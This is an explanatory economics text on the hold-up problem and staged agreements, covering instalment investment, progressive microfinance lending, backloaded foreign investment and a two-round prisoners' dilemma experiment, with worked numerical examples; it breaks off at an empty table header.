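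## Investment under the threat of hold-up

A supplier who has paid for a mould that only makes door panels for one car maker can't sell those panels to anyone else. The car maker can therefore insist on a price that doesn't cover the cost of the mould. Economists call it *hold-up* when one party uses its bargaining power to capture the return on an investment that the other has already sunk. Suppliers who expect this invest too little, or not at all.

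### Why the seller invests too little

Suppose a seller spends k on equipment, which lets her make goods worth 2√k to the only possible buyer. The surplus, 2√k − k, is greatest at k = 1, where she spends 1 to make goods worth 2.

If the two agree on a price only after she has invested, what she spent no longer affects the bargaining. If they split the value of the goods equally, she gets √k − k, which is greatest at k = 0.25. The goods are then worth only 1, and the surplus is 0.75 instead of the maximum of 1. Beyond this point, another dollar of investment still adds more than a dollar of value, but she receives only half of it. If the buyer could take the goods without paying, she would invest nothing.

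A contract could solve the problem if a court could check what the seller had done. Often the buyer can see the quality of the seller's work, but neither side could prove it to a judge. Another remedy is to change who owns the assets. *Split it up to Create Incentives* (Martin and Schlag, 2020) gives an example, based on the work of Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, in which two firms each invest before they bargain. Hold-up reduces their joint surplus from 2 to 1.875. Giving one firm all the assets raises it to 1.92, which recovers only about a third of the loss.

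### Paying for the work in instalments

Pitchford and Snyder (2004), in *A solution to the hold-up problem involving gradual investment*, consider the worst case, where the buyer can enjoy whatever the seller has built without paying for it. They divide the work into instalments, each with three steps:

1. The seller invests a little more, and the buyer sees how much.
2. The buyer pays her for it.
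3. With probability θ, the relationship breaks down for outside reasons. Otherwise they return to the first step.

If either the buyer or the seller fails to do their part, both stop for good. The buyer uses what the seller has built once the process ends. Nobody discounts the future in this model, but the risk of breakdown has a similar effect, with 1 − θ in place of the discount factor δ.

In the best equilibrium, the buyer pays exactly what each instalment cost the seller, so the seller breaks even and the buyer keeps the whole surplus. A higher price would reduce the buyer's gain from continuing, and therefore what he would lose by cheating.

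Let kₜ be the seller's total investment after instalment t, and u(kₜ) its value to the buyer. If he refuses to pay for that instalment, he saves kₜ − kₜ₋₁ but gets nothing further. He therefore pays only if

kₜ − kₜ₋₁ ≤ expected surplus from continuing − surplus from stopping at kₜ.

On the best path this constraint holds with equality at every instalment, as it does in Lockwood and Thomas's game. The buyer is then indifferent between cheating now and cheating one instalment later. Waiting costs him today's payment and gets him the next instalment with probability 1 − θ, so

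kₜ − kₜ₋₁ = (1 − θ)[u(kₜ₊₁) − u(kₜ)].

Each instalment can cost no more than the prospect of the next one is worth. The table shows the result in Pitchford and Snyder's example, where u(k) = 2√k and θ = 0.1.

| Instalment | Cost | Total invested | Share of efficient surplus if work stops here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.203 | 0.203 | 70% |
| 2 | 0.114 | 0.316 | 81% |
| 3 | 0.075 | 0.392 | 86% |
| 4 | 0.054 | 0.446 | 89% |
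| 5 | 0.041 | 0.487 | 91% |
| 10 | 0.016 | 0.601 | 95% |
| Limit | | 0.81 | 99% |

The instalments shrink because the buyer has less future work to lose as the project progresses. (In Neher's model of venture capital, they can eventually grow, because early investments build up collateral that protects the investor.) Total investment never falls, just as the level of cooperation never falls in a game with irreversible steps. In this example, the square root of total investment follows exactly the same path as the levels of cooperation in Lockwood and Thomas's curved example with δ = 0.9.

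The process is almost certain to end eventually, after ten instalments on average when θ = 0.1. It works because neither side knows which instalment will be the last. If both knew that the tenth was the last, the buyer wouldn't pay for it, and the process would unravel like any other game with a known end.

A lower risk of breakdown brings the parties closer to efficiency. In the example, total investment approaches (1 − θ)² if the relationship survives, and the expected surplus is 1 − θ. With θ = 0.01, these are 0.98 and 0.99. Pitchford and Snyder prove more generally that the expected surplus approaches the efficient level as θ approaches zero, and they expect similar results if the friction is impatience instead. But even then the seller can't make most of the investment at the start. Her first instalment in the example is (1 − θ)²/4, which is always less than a quarter of the efficient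 investment.

If the risk of breakdown, θ, is too high, the scheme can't start. The first dollar of investment has to be worth more than 1/(1 − θ) dollars to the buyer. If it is worth $1.50, θ must be below one third.

### Investing more while bargaining continues

In Pitchford and Snyder's model, the parties follow a schedule of payments and don't bargain over the price as they go. Che and Sákovics (2004), in *A Dynamic Theory of Holdup*, let the parties bargain and keep investing until they agree. Hold-up then need not cause underinvestment if the parties are patient enough and each party's share of the value covers the cost of its own investment.

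Suppose the seller in the earlier example, whose investment of k is worth 2√k, can add to it in each period. Either she or the buyer, chosen with equal probability, then proposes a price. If the other refuses, they try again a period later. In one equilibrium, she invests 1/(2 − δ)² in the first period and they agree immediately. Her investment is 0.25 if δ = 0, as before, about 0.83 if δ = 0.9, and about 0.98 if δ = 0.99.

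Suppose δ = 0.9 but the seller invests only 0.25. The goods are now worth 1, but the buyer won't accept half of that. He expects her to make up the shortfall in the next period, when he would get about 0.91, which is worth 0.82 to him today. The seller could offer him 0.82, but she would keep only 0.18 and does better by waiting too. She therefore makes the rest of the investment a period late and ends up with a profit of 0.05 instead of 0.08.

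A patient buyer's payoff hardly depends on how much the seller has invested so far, because the buyer can wait for the rest. The seller therefore bears nearly all the loss from any shortfall in investment, whereas in the one-off case the buyer bears half of it.

This result doesn't require investment to be gradual. In the example, the seller invests everything at once because of what the buyer would expect if she didn't. In Pitchford and Snyder's model, by contrast, a seller who did all the work at once would never get paid.

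The condition about shares matters because the seller can always choose not to invest. At the efficient level she spends 1 and gets half of 2, which just covers her cost. If she had only a 40 per cent chance of proposing the price in each period, she would get back only 0.8 and would not invest. Che and Sákovics attribute the remaining inefficiency to cases like this, not to sharing the surplus itself.

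Patience doesn't guarantee efficiency either. In the example, there is another equilibrium in which both parties expect the seller to stop at 0.25, and she does. She prefers this equilibrium because it gives her a profit of 0.25.

### When to pay the ferryman

Martin and Schlag show how two parties can overcome hold-up in a fixed number of steps, using the example of a ferryman and a passenger. If the passenger pays before crossing the river, the ferryman has no reason to row, but once the passenger has crossed, he has no reason to pay. They object that Pitchford and Snyder's scheme needs infinitely many instalments and never quite delivers the whole good.

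Their own scheme relies on a slightly weaker idea of equilibrium, in which a player sticks to the plan unless deviating would gain him more than some small amount ε. He may dislike breaking a promise, find it embarrassing, or think the gain isn't worth the trouble. Only one of the players needs to behave this way.

The ferryman rows the passenger across, the passenger pays the whole fare at the dock while still on board, and the ferryman then lets him off. Suppose that rowing costs the ferryman 6, the fare is 10 and reaching the other side is worth 20 to the passenger. At the dock, the passenger is willing to pay 10 for something worth 20. Once paid, the ferryman would save a little effort by not opening the gate, but too little to tempt him. The passenger knows this and pays, so the ferryman is willing to row. Two rounds are enough, however hard the crossing is.

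In *Finite Horizon Holdup and How to Cross the River*, Martin and Schlag (2017) instead have the passenger pay most of the fare when the boat is almost across and a small remainder on landing. This version never needs more than three rounds.

The last step has to require little from the person who takes it and be valuable to the other. Martin and Schlag suggest that people could create such a step on purpose. Someone selling a bicycle by post could send it without the joint that holds the handlebars, wait for full payment, and then send the joint.

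Most work has no such convenient last piece, because its value builds up along the way. The parties then need more rounds, and they should work out the size of each one backwards from the end:

- The last payment is ε. The last piece of work can cost 2ε, because the seller will also overlook a loss of ε.
- Each earlier piece of work costs as much as the next piece is worth to the buyer, who pays exactly that cost.
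- The first piece is whatever remains.

The second rule is Pitchford and Snyder's equation without the risk of breakdown. If ε is 1 per cent of the total surplus, the seller whose investment is worth 2√k reaches the efficient level within 18 rounds. The first five pieces cost about 0.23, 0.16, 0.11, 0.08 and 0.06, which together make up 64 per cent of the investment. The later pieces shrink to 0.02 by the end.

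Splitting the investment into equal pieces would take 50 rounds, because no piece could be larger than what the buyer is willing to pay for near the end. The table gives the 2017 paper's number of rounds for other values of ε. The last column shows the case where the parties take any gain, however small, except that the buyer overlooks a small gain at the final payment.

| ε, as a share of the surplus | Shrinking pieces | Equal pieces | Small gains overlooked only at the end |
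|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18 | 50 | 393 |
| 5% | 7 | 10 | 74 |
| 10% | 4 | 5 | 35 |

The scheme is much slower in the last column because the final payment of 0.01 leaves the buyer very little gain from the last piece of work. That piece is worth just over 0.01 to him, so he would pay only about 0.000025 for the piece before it.

The figure of 18 rounds therefore depends on people being willing to pass up small gains at every step. This seems reasonable for a ferry ride, but 1 per cent of the surplus from a large construction project could be a million dollars. When value builds up continuously, the number of rounds grows without limit as ε approaches zero.

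In the 2017 version of the ferry crossing, Martin and Schlag point out that a passenger who trusts the ferryman to overlook small gains, and so pays most of the fare before the last stretch, loses heavily if the ferryman does care about them. Having the parties overlook small gains only at the end reduces this risk, but it requires many more rounds when the value builds up along the way.

### When splitting the work doesn't help

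Some investments can't be made in stages. A seller can't build a tenth of a furnace, wait for payment and then build the next tenth, so Pitchford and Snyder's scheme would not protect her. She may still be able to hold back something small that the buyer needs, as the ferryman does.

Even when the work is divisible, a fixed cost of inspecting each instalment makes Pitchford and Snyder's scheme unravel. In their example, the tenth instalment adds less than 0.005 to the surplus, so it would not be worth inspecting at a cost of 0.005. The parties could therefore foresee a last worthwhile instalment, and the buyer would refuse to pay for it. Pitchford and Snyder suggest that a little altruism might prevent this, if the seller were willing to do the last bit of work for free. Small costs are less of a problem in Martin and Schlag's scheme, which already has a last instalment.

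Delay also makes splitting harder, because a buyer who discounts the future puts less weight on the next instalment. In an earlier version of *Split it up to Create Incentives*, Martin and Schlag (2019) calculate that lowering the discount factor per round from 1 to 0.9 raises the number of rounds from seven to nine when ε = 0.05, and from 18 to 50 when ε = 0.01.

Splitting an investment and its payment into stages can even do harm where courts work well. A buyer who refuses to pay for a whole factory risks a lawsuit, but a single missed instalment may be too small to sue over.

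### Returns that the other party cannot see

The buyer in Pitchford and Snyder's model has to see each instalment before he pays for it. In general, though, letting the other side see an investment's return can ease or worsen hold-up. Halac (2015), in *Investing in a Relationship*, studies a firm that makes a single investment before it starts to deal with a worker. The investment's returns may turn out high or low, and they last as long as the relationship does. The firm also wants effort from the worker that no court can verify, so it promises him a bonus that it could refuse to pay.

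Suppose first that the worker can see the returns and that the firm has the bargaining power. The firm's promise of a bonus is credible only if the firm would lose at least as much by breaking it as by paying. If the relationship is worth 10 per period to the firm, δ is 0.8 and a broken promise ends the relationship, the firm would lose 40 by breaking its word, so it can credibly promise a bonus of up to 40. If the investment raises the value of the relationship to 12 per period, the limit rises to 48, and the worker has a reason to work harder.

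The firm therefore gains twice from investing, and it invests more than it would if a court could enforce the bonus. Effort is lower, but Halac shows that total surplus can still be higher if the returns on the investment are important enough.

If the worker has the bargaining power, he can demand the returns on the firm's investment for himself, which is the usual hold-up problem. Hiding the returns protects the firm, because it can pretend that high returns are low. Unless the parties discount the future heavily, no wage demand by the worker will make it reveal the truth. But a worker who can't see the returns also responds less to them, so the investment increases his effort less. Secrecy therefore raises efficiency when the worker is likely to set the terms and lowers it when the firm is. In practice, a firm might want to show its profits to employees but hide them from a powerful supplier.

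Secrecy can also help in a single transaction. In *The hold-up problem with flexible unobservable investments* (Krähmer, 2024), a buyer secretly invests to raise her valuation of a good, and the seller has all the bargaining power. If the cost of investing rises more than proportionally, the buyer keeps some of the surplus, and total welfare is higher than if the seller could see her valuation.

These results don't show that instalments would work if the parties couldn't see each other's progress. Halac's firm makes its whole investment at the start, and Krähmer's buyer never has to persuade anyone to pay for the next stage. In Guéron's model of joint projects, even slight errors in monitoring destroy gradual cooperation, and errors in inspecting a seller's work might have a similar effect.

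### Staged work in practice

American governments spend billions of dollars through contracts that let them order work in stages and stop if they are dissatisfied. Pitchford and Snyder cite passenger rail in Atlanta and affordable housing renovation in Baltimore, and see a resemblance to their scheme. But Martin and Schlag note that such contracts often divide the work into equal parts, whereas under both theories the stages should start large and get smaller. Contractors also have other reasons to do good work, such as hoping for further contracts, so the popularity of these arrangements is only weak evidence for either theory.

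Laboratory experiments give some support to the idea that cooperation can survive a known end. In the *centipede game*, two players take turns deciding whether to take the larger share of a growing pot of money or leave it for the other. If both are selfish and expect the other to be, the first player takes the larger share immediately. Pitchford and Snyder cite an experiment by Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey in which subjects usually let the pot grow for several rounds. The result fits Pitchford and Snyder's suggestion that slight altruism could keep a finite series of instalments going, but the subjects weren't choosing how to divide an investment.

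*The Importance of Hold-up in Contracting*, a field experiment by Iyer and Schoar, comes closer to the original problem. It examines how an investment that is useful only within one relationship affects the contract people agree on beforehand and how they settle a hold-up afterwards. It doesn't test whether splitting the investment into steps would prevent the hold-up.

Martin and Schlag (2017) called for experiments on how people use the chance to split investments and payments. In Duffy and colleagues' experiment on joint projects, subjects gave more when they had several rounds, even in versions where the theory predicted no increase. A higher total investment under a staged scheme would therefore not be enough to show that the threat of losing later stages had caused it. A good test would also have to look at the size of the instalments.

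## Loans that grow with repayment

A lender hands over the money first and then depends on the borrower to repay it. If no court will enforce the debt and the borrower has no collateral (property she could take if he didn't pay), her main threat is to refuse him the next loan. Many microfinance institutions, which make small loans to poor people, also promise a bigger loan once the borrower repays, which economists call *progressive lending*. Dasgupta and Mookherjee (2023), in *A theory of progressive lending*, report that every microfinance institution in India, Bangladesh and Vietnam listed in a 2017 industry source lends this way.

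Theorists give two main reasons for increasing loans as borrowers repay. Small first loans can help a lender sort reliable borrowers from unreliable ones. Growing loans can also give a borrower more to lose by defaulting, even if the lender already knows how reliable the borrower is.

### What a defaulter has to lose

Ghosh, Mookherjee and Ray (1999), in *Credit Rationing in Developing Countries*, begin with a lender and a borrower who know everything about each other. In each period the borrower uses a loan L to produce goods worth F(L), and then owes the lender R. If he defaults, he keeps R but never gets another loan from her. From then on he has an outside option worth v per period. If the loan stays the same size, he repays only if

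R ≤ δ[F(L) − v].

Suppose F(L) = 22√L, the discount factor δ is 0.8 and the lender breaks even at 10 per cent interest. The efficient loan is 100, which produces goods worth 220 and leaves the borrower 110 after he repays. The lender can enforce this loan if the borrower's outside option is worth at most 82.5 per period. If it is worth 85, the largest loan she can enforce is about 90. If it is worth 88, she can enforce only a loan of 64, and above 88 she can't enforce any constant loan.

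A constant loan can also be too small. With an outside option of 85, a constant loan below about 43 fails because a lifetime of such loans is worth too little to the borrower. A lender can start with a tiny loan only if he expects larger ones to follow.

### Lending to a friend or an enemy

In Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), one person must decide whether to trust a second person whose motives are uncertain. The second person can become credible by behaving reliably for a while, but at some point he may benefit from exploiting his reputation.

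An example shows why this can make loans grow. Suppose a borrower has a 60 per cent chance of being a friend, who always repays, and is otherwise an enemy, who repays only when it benefits him. The lender earns 20 cents on each dollar repaid and loses the whole dollar if the borrower defaults. On a single loan, she would lose an average of 28 cents per dollar.

Now suppose the lender makes three loans, of 100, 111 and 123, and stops lending if the borrower defaults. Both sides know that the third loan is the last. For simplicity, suppose also that an enemy earns nothing from a loan he repays and that his discount factor is 0.9. Defaulting on 111 next period is then worth the same to him as defaulting on 100 today, so enemies can spread out their defaults, as bad agents do in Hua and Watson's trust game. If one in six borrowers defaults on the first loan, and one in six of the remaining borrowers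 defaults on the second, the lender breaks even on both. A borrower who has repaid both loans has an 86 per cent chance of being a friend, so the lender expects a small profit on the third, even though every remaining enemy defaults on it.

If all three loans were 100, every enemy would default on the first. The lender would lose an average of 28 on that loan and earn back only 24 from friends on the other two. If the loans grew faster than 11 per cent, every enemy would wait for the last one, much as bad types wait in Watson's screening model when the stakes rise too quickly.

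A general problem for this explanation is that borrowers who plan to default can imitate those who plan to repay. Dasgupta and Mookherjee cite a two-period model by Philippe Aghion and Jonathan Morduch in which the borrower repays the first loan to get a larger second one, then defaults on that. In a model by Shapiro with borrowers of uncertain patience, almost all borrowers default even in the efficient equilibrium. Dasgupta and Mookherjee argue that such models fit microfinance poorly because repayment rates there are close to 100 per cent. Worldwide, less than 10 per cent of microfinance lending is at risk, by a measure based on loans outstanding for more than 30 days.

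Lenders can reward a good record with better terms as well as larger loans. In a 1989 model by Douglas Diamond, interest rates fall as default becomes less likely. A good reputation is then worth more, so borrowers take fewer excessive risks. *Collateral and Reputation* (2025) finds that owning an asset can make a borrower keener to borrow and build a reputation, because he can pledge the asset as collateral. This doesn't work if the asset's price is very low or very high compared with his other income, since he would rather sell it.

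### Defaulters who find another lender

A borrower's outside option often includes borrowing from somebody else. Ghosh and colleagues suppose that each new lender a defaulter approaches discovers his record with probability p and turns him away. If she doesn't, he gets the same loan as everyone else. Let w be the payoff per period of a borrower in good standing. The defaulter's outside option is then

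v = w(1 − p)/(1 − δp).

With δ = 0.8 and p = 0.5, v is still 83 per cent of w, because a defaulter expects to find a new lender quickly. The table continues the example in which the efficient loan is 100.

| Chance that a new lender discovers the default | Defaulter's outside option per period | Loan that lenders can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| 62.5% | 82.5 | 100 |
| 55% | 87.1 | 77 |
| 50% | 88.0 | 64 |
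| Below 50% | no equilibrium | none |

Below 50 per cent, lenders can't solve the problem by all agreeing to make smaller loans. If everyone else offered small loans, defaulting would become less attractive, and a single lender could safely lend her own borrower more. Once every lender did so, a defaulter could get a large loan elsewhere, and no loan would be safe.

Lenders can also deter default by refusing some applicants at random, including honest ones. If p is only 20 per cent, they can restore the last workable case in the table by refusing 37.5 per cent of applicants whose records look clean. A defaulter then faces a 50 per cent chance of rejection each time he applies. Competition leaves lenders with no profit in this version of the model, so they lose nothing by refusing an honest borrower.

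Ghosh and Ray (2016), in *Information and Enforcement in Informal Credit Markets*, consider the extreme case where lenders never share credit histories. Some borrowers are "natural defaulters", who never repay. If there are enough of them, lenders offer strangers only a small loan, possibly at a higher interest rate, and raise the limit after they repay. An ordinary borrower who defaults has to start again with a small loan from his next lender.

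The opening loans may have to be very small. In the example, suppose that p is zero and lenders can still break even at 10 per cent interest. Opening loans of about 1 and 7, followed by 100 in every later period, would be enough to deter default. The first two loans are so small because the first few dollars are very productive here, so a larger opening loan would make it too attractive to default and start again.

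The natural defaulters have the same effect as the myopic players in Ghosh and Ray's earlier model. If there are too few of them, small opening loans are not enough, and lenders also have to exclude some borrowers at random. When lenders can choose whether to collect information about applicants, the market may have several equilibria, so poor information can result from a failure to coordinate.

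### Why a country might wait for its share

A lender can gain by starting small even when he knows that the borrower has no hidden motives. The simplest case is *backloading*, which means delaying a party's rewards until late in the relationship so that he has more to lose by cheating.

Thomas and Worrall (1990), in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*, study a company that invests in a foreign country whose government can seize everything the investment produces. If the government does so, the company never invests there again. Suppose that an investment of I produces goods worth 20√I and lasts one period, and that δ is 0.8 for both sides. The efficient investment is 100, which produces goods worth 200.

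Among constant plans, the company earns the most by investing 64 and paying the country 32 in every period. Seizing the goods would give the country 160 once, which is worth the same as receiving 32 per period forever. The table compares this plan with one that delays the payments.

| | Constant plan | Delayed plan, first period | Delayed plan, later periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 64 | 64 | 100 |
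| Value of goods | 160 | 160 | 200 |
| Payment to country | 32 | 0 | 40 |
| Company's profit | 64 | 96 | 60 |

The country gets the same total value from either plan, 160, but the company gets 336 from the delayed plan and only 320 from the constant one. The country loses nothing by waiting in the first period, since it gets larger payments later. From the second period on, its current and future payments are together worth 200, so the company can trust it with goods worth 200, which makes the efficient investment safe.

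If the company can choose any plan, it starts much lower, investing about 28, 43 and 67 in the first three periods and 100 in each period after that. It pays the country nothing until the third period. The company's value rises to 361, but the country's falls to 105. Their combined value is 466, compared with 496 under the delayed plan in the table. So backloading can help both sides, but a powerful investor may backload more than is best for the two together.

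In another of Thomas and Worrall's examples, the investment produces nothing half the time. With a discount factor of 7/8, investment starts at about 26 per cent of the efficient level and reaches that level after three good periods. It doesn't rise after a bad period, because the country had nothing to seize and the company didn't need to promise the country more. With a discount factor of 5/8, investment starts at about 10 per cent of the efficient level and stops rising at 83 per cent.

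To allow for renegotiation after a seizure, Thomas and Worrall also consider a milder threat, in which the relationship restarts on the terms best for the company. Investment still rises gradually, but in the simplest case the discount factor needed for investment to reach the efficient level goes up from 0.5 to about 0.71.

Expropriation was common when economists began to study this problem. Thomas and Worrall cite a count of 1,535 firms that 76 developing countries forced to give up ownership between 1960 and 1976. They also report that some companies staged their investments so they would have something new to offer when governments pressed them. Imperial Oil cancelled a tar sands project in Canada in 1981 and later resumed it in six stages. One executive explained, "We want to make sure the incentives are still there". But the company had other reasons to be careful, because oil prices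 had fallen and Canada had changed its energy policy.

### How bargaining power affects the start

Ray (2002), in *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, shows the same pattern in many relationships where only one side can cheat. A principal, such as a lender or an employer, keeps to the current agreement but can refuse to make another. An agent, such as a borrower or a worker, can break the agreement at any time. If the parties can't enforce the fully efficient outcome, every agreement that is efficient among those they can enforce ends up, after a finite number of periods, on the terms that are best for the agent.

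In Ray's credit example, a lender with some bargaining power makes larger and larger loans at first and takes almost everything the borrower produces. Loans then stop growing, and the borrower pays only enough to cover the lender's costs. The lender's profit on each loan rises through most of the first phase, then falls to zero. Employment follows a similar pattern, with new workers working longer and longer hours but getting almost no benefit from the job until later.

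Bargaining power affects how long the first phase lasts but not the final terms. If the borrower has all the bargaining power, he gets the final loan immediately. In this model, loans grow only because the lender wants a share of the gains and does best by taking it early.

But once the lender's good years are over, she would like to replace the borrower with a new one. Ray acknowledges that if she could do this without losing anything, the first phase would disappear, and every efficient agreement would have constant terms. The first phase survives if new borrowers can see how she treated the old ones, or if finding and training a replacement is expensive. It also disappears if the parties bargain again in every period with the same relative power, since the lender would never accept worse terms later.

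### A stake that grows with the business

Loans can also grow when lenders compete and make no profit. In Albuquerque and Hopenhayn's *Optimal Lending Contracts and Firm Dynamics* (2004), a borrower with no money of his own needs working capital for a business. In their simplest example, he can run off with the capital, but then he loses the business. The lender can therefore safely advance no more than what continuing the business is worth to the borrower.

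Suppose that working capital of k produces revenue of 1.2k − 0.0005k² and the interest rate is 10 per cent. The efficient loan is 100, which earns a profit of 5 per period after interest. Even if that profit lasts for ever, it is worth only 50, so a borrower who received 100 at the start would take the money and leave.

The best safe contract starts with a loan of about 46. The lender holds all the profits on the borrower's behalf, with interest, and pays him nothing until the loan reaches 100. As long as he takes nothing out, the value of his stake grows at the interest rate, so the loan can grow with it, by 10 per cent per period.

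| Loan | Size of loan | Profits held for the borrower | Value of future profits | Borrower's stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 45.7 | 0 | 45.7 | 45.7 |
| 4th | 60.8 | 12.4 | 48.4 | 60.8 |
| 7th | 81.0 | 31.2 | 49.8 | 81.0 |
| 10th | 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 |

By the tenth loan, the retained profits have grown to about 58. The lender can pay out 8 and keep 50 as a bond that the borrower would lose by running off. From then on, the borrower gets 10 per period, half profit and half interest on his bond. The value of his future profits rises only from 46 to 50, so almost all of the increase in his stake comes from the money he has left with the lender.

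The borrower has to trust the lender to give this money back, and Albuquerque and Hopenhayn assume that she always does. If she could refuse to pay whenever she owed him money, no loan would be safe in this example. A constant loan would earn profits worth less than the loan itself, so the borrower would always do better by running off with it. If the business had a set-up cost, the retained profits would first go towards repaying that cost, and the first loan would be smaller.

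In Neher's 1999 model of staged finance, a founder can demand better terms from the investor by threatening to withdraw his skills. Early rounds of finance turn his ideas into assets that would still be worth something without him. These assets serve as the investor's collateral for later rounds, which can therefore be larger.

### A defaulter who can save the money

A borrower who runs off with working capital may be able to set up a similar business elsewhere. In the last example, a borrower who took the first loan and kept his business this way would still have 45.7 in working capital and no debt, so he would rather default than repay.

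Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff made a general version of this objection in 1989. If a borrower who defaults loses only the chance to borrow again, any contract that keeps him from defaulting loses money for the lender, because he could instead default, save what he would have repaid, and use it to finance himself.

Dasgupta and Mookherjee reply that borrowers who default usually lose something else as well. A microfinance borrower may lose training or help with marketing, which makes her business less productive even if she keeps her land and tools. They also cite an estimate that default costs a country 2.9 per cent of its national income at first and 4.3 per cent after five years, before the loss fades.

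However small this extra cost is, the lender can make some loans to a borrower who is already fairly wealthy. The prospect of reaching that position then gives a poorer borrower a reason to repay. In the best contract, wealth, investment and loans all grow towards an efficient steady state. The borrower never quite reaches it, because she also wants to spend some of her income along the way. In Albuquerque and Hopenhayn's model, the borrower doesn't mind waiting for his income, so he can leave all his profits with the lender until he reaches the efficient loan.

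Dasgupta and Mookherjee assume that the lender can commit to a long contract and that the borrower can't switch to another lender after defaulting. Other models suggest that if a profit-seeking lender can't commit, the borrower may stay poor and dependent on loans instead of gradually building up wealth.

### Evidence from lenders

Larger first loans seem to increase default. Carlson (2018), in *Dynamic Incentives in Credit Markets*, studied a digital lender in Africa that relied on the promise of future loans to encourage repayment. Sharp changes in the lender's rules created natural experiments in loan size, and new borrowers who received larger first loans were more likely to default. This supports the idea that a lender should be careful at the start, but it doesn't separate the two explanations. A larger loan lets a borrower who intends to default take more, and it also increases the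 temptation for an ordinary borrower who has little stake in the relationship yet.

The threat to withhold loans works only if lenders can recognise a defaulter. In 2012, Xavier Giné, Jessica Goldberg and Dean Yang reported a randomised experiment in Malawi, where people could often avoid a bad credit record by using another name. Fingerprinting borrowers substantially increased repayment among those most likely to default, but had no effect on the rest. This fits a model with different types of borrower, only some of whom need the threat. The experiment tested the threat of losing future credit, not the effect of making loans grow.

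Choudhary and Jain (2022), in *Credit access and relational contracts*, tested whether banks in rural Pakistan lend so little because they lack information about farmers or because they can't enforce repayment. They randomly varied loan terms and found that enforcement was the main problem. That makes explanations for growing loans based on what a borrower has to lose more plausible there than those based only on sorting borrowers.

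Evidence from American small businesses is less direct. Mitchell Petersen and Raghuram Rajan found in 1994 that firms with closer ties to their lenders could get more credit, while the effects on interest rates were smaller. One would expect this if lenders extend more credit as they come to trust a borrower, but it may also be that better firms keep their lenders for longer. In Hua's data on government-backed loans, first-time borrowers got larger loans than repeat borrowers.

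High repayment rates in microfinance don't show whether growing loans improve repayment, because lenders often combine them with frequent instalments and with group loans, where members are responsible for each other's debts. An experiment could isolate the effect of growing loans by giving everyone the same first loan and varying only how much the next one would grow after repayment.

### Small first loans and the end of growth

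Critics object that the first loans may be too small to be useful, and the theory partly supports them. Egli (2004), in *Progressive Lending as an Enforcement Mechanism in Microfinance Programs*, finds that progressive lending creates a strong tendency to split projects into smaller parts. A borrower may even have to carry out less productive parts first, so that he still has something valuable to gain by repaying.

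How much value the business loses by starting with a smaller loan depends on the project. In the example based on Albuquerque and Hopenhayn's model, starting with a loan of 46 instead of 100 reduces the value of the business by only about 9 per cent, because smaller loans earn nearly as much. But if the business needed at least 60 to operate, the lender couldn't start lending. Dyotona Dasgupta and Prabal Roy Chowdhury offer a possible solution, a model in which the borrower saves with the lender while taking smaller loans. He would lose these savings if he defaulted, so they act as growing collateral until he can afford the larger project.

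Larger loans don't help everyone. Gharad Bryan, Dean Karlan and Adam Osman reported in 2024 that randomly offering larger loans to small businesses in Egypt had little effect on average. Profits rose substantially among the businesses they predicted would benefit most, but fell among the weakest. Keeping loans small therefore seems to limit the profits of the most capable borrowers, but may protect others from taking on too much debt. A good repayment record may not distinguish the two groups, since a borrower can repay reliably without being able to use a larger loan well.

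The other objection is that loans can't grow forever. If a borrower repays only because the next loan will be larger, the borrower will default on the largest loan. A lender who expects this won't make that loan, which removes the reason to repay the one before it, and so on back to the first. This is a serious problem for schemes with a known last loan, unless some borrowers would repay that loan anyway.

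But loans don't have to keep growing if the borrower's stake stays large enough. In the working-capital example, the loan stops at 100, and the borrower continues to repay because he would lose future profits and a bond together worth 100 if he ran off with the money. If the lender stopped at 100 but had paid out all the profits along the way, the borrower would have a stake of only 50 and would run off. Loans also level off in Ray's model and in Dasgupta and Mookherjee's.

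## Experiments that divide the stakes of a prisoners' dilemma

Lending can continue even when everyone knows which loan will be the last, if enough borrowers would repay that loan anyway. Many people also cooperate in a prisoners' dilemma that they will play only once. Andreoni and Samuelson (2006), in *Building rational cooperation*, ask how a two-round relationship can make the best use of this willingness to cooperate. They keep the total stakes fixed and vary how much of them falls in the second round.

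### The game

In each round, a player can either pull x tokens to himself or push 3x tokens to his partner. If both push, each gets 3x, and if both pull, each gets x. If only one pushes, he gets nothing and the other gets 4x. Pushing is the cooperative choice, and a player who pushes always gives up the x tokens he could have pulled.

The values of x in the two rounds, x₁ and x₂, add up to 10. Let s be the second round's share of this total. With s = 0.6, for example, a player can pull 4 or push 12 in the first round, then pull 6 or push 18 in the second. Starting small means s is above 0.5. The players see the result of the first round before playing the second.

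If both players cared only about their own tokens, and both knew it, cooperation would unravel however the stakes were divided. Starting small can help only if some players care about something besides their own tokens, or if others think they might.

### People who cooperate if others do

Andreoni and Samuelson assume that each person has a threshold, a, and cooperates in a single round if he thinks the chance that his partner will cooperate is at least a. Someone with a threshold below 0 always cooperates, and someone with a threshold above 1 never does. Those in between are conditional cooperators. Players know their own thresholds but not their partners', and the thresholds don't depend on the size of the stakes.

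Suppose that thresholds are spread evenly from −0.5 to 1.5. A quarter of people then always cooperate in a single round, a quarter never do and half are conditional cooperators. In equilibrium, everyone with a threshold below 0.5 cooperates. That is half the population, the minimum share at which a person with a threshold of 0.5 would cooperate.

When a second round follows, cooperating in the first also makes a partner more hopeful and so more likely to cooperate later. Moving stakes into the second round therefore has two opposing effects.

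One effect of dividing the stakes is that a player risks less by cooperating in the first round and has more to gain if his partner reciprocates. More conditional cooperators therefore take the risk, and pairs who can trust each other find this out while most of the tokens are still to come.

The other is that cooperation becomes a cheaper lure. A selfish player who intends to pull in the second round gives up x₁ tokens by pushing in the first, and a partner who pushes in the second round is worth 3x₂ to him. He therefore gains from pretending if this raises the chance that his partner will push by at least

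x₁/(3x₂).

The chance has to rise by 33 percentage points with equal stakes, by 22 with s = 0.6, and by less than 4 with s = 0.9. As more selfish players pretend, a partner's cooperation in the first round becomes weaker evidence of what he will do in the second. For a similar reason, bad agents in Hua and Watson's trust game wait when the stakes rise too fast.

Andreoni and Samuelson work through an example with the evenly spread thresholds above. If p is the chance that the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth ⅝(p − a) per unit of stakes and defecting is worth ⅛(p − a). The table combines the resulting behaviour with the token payoffs of the game. Together, the two players can earn between 20 and 60 tokens.

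| Share of stakes in second round, s | Cooperate in first round | Cooperate in second round | Average joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
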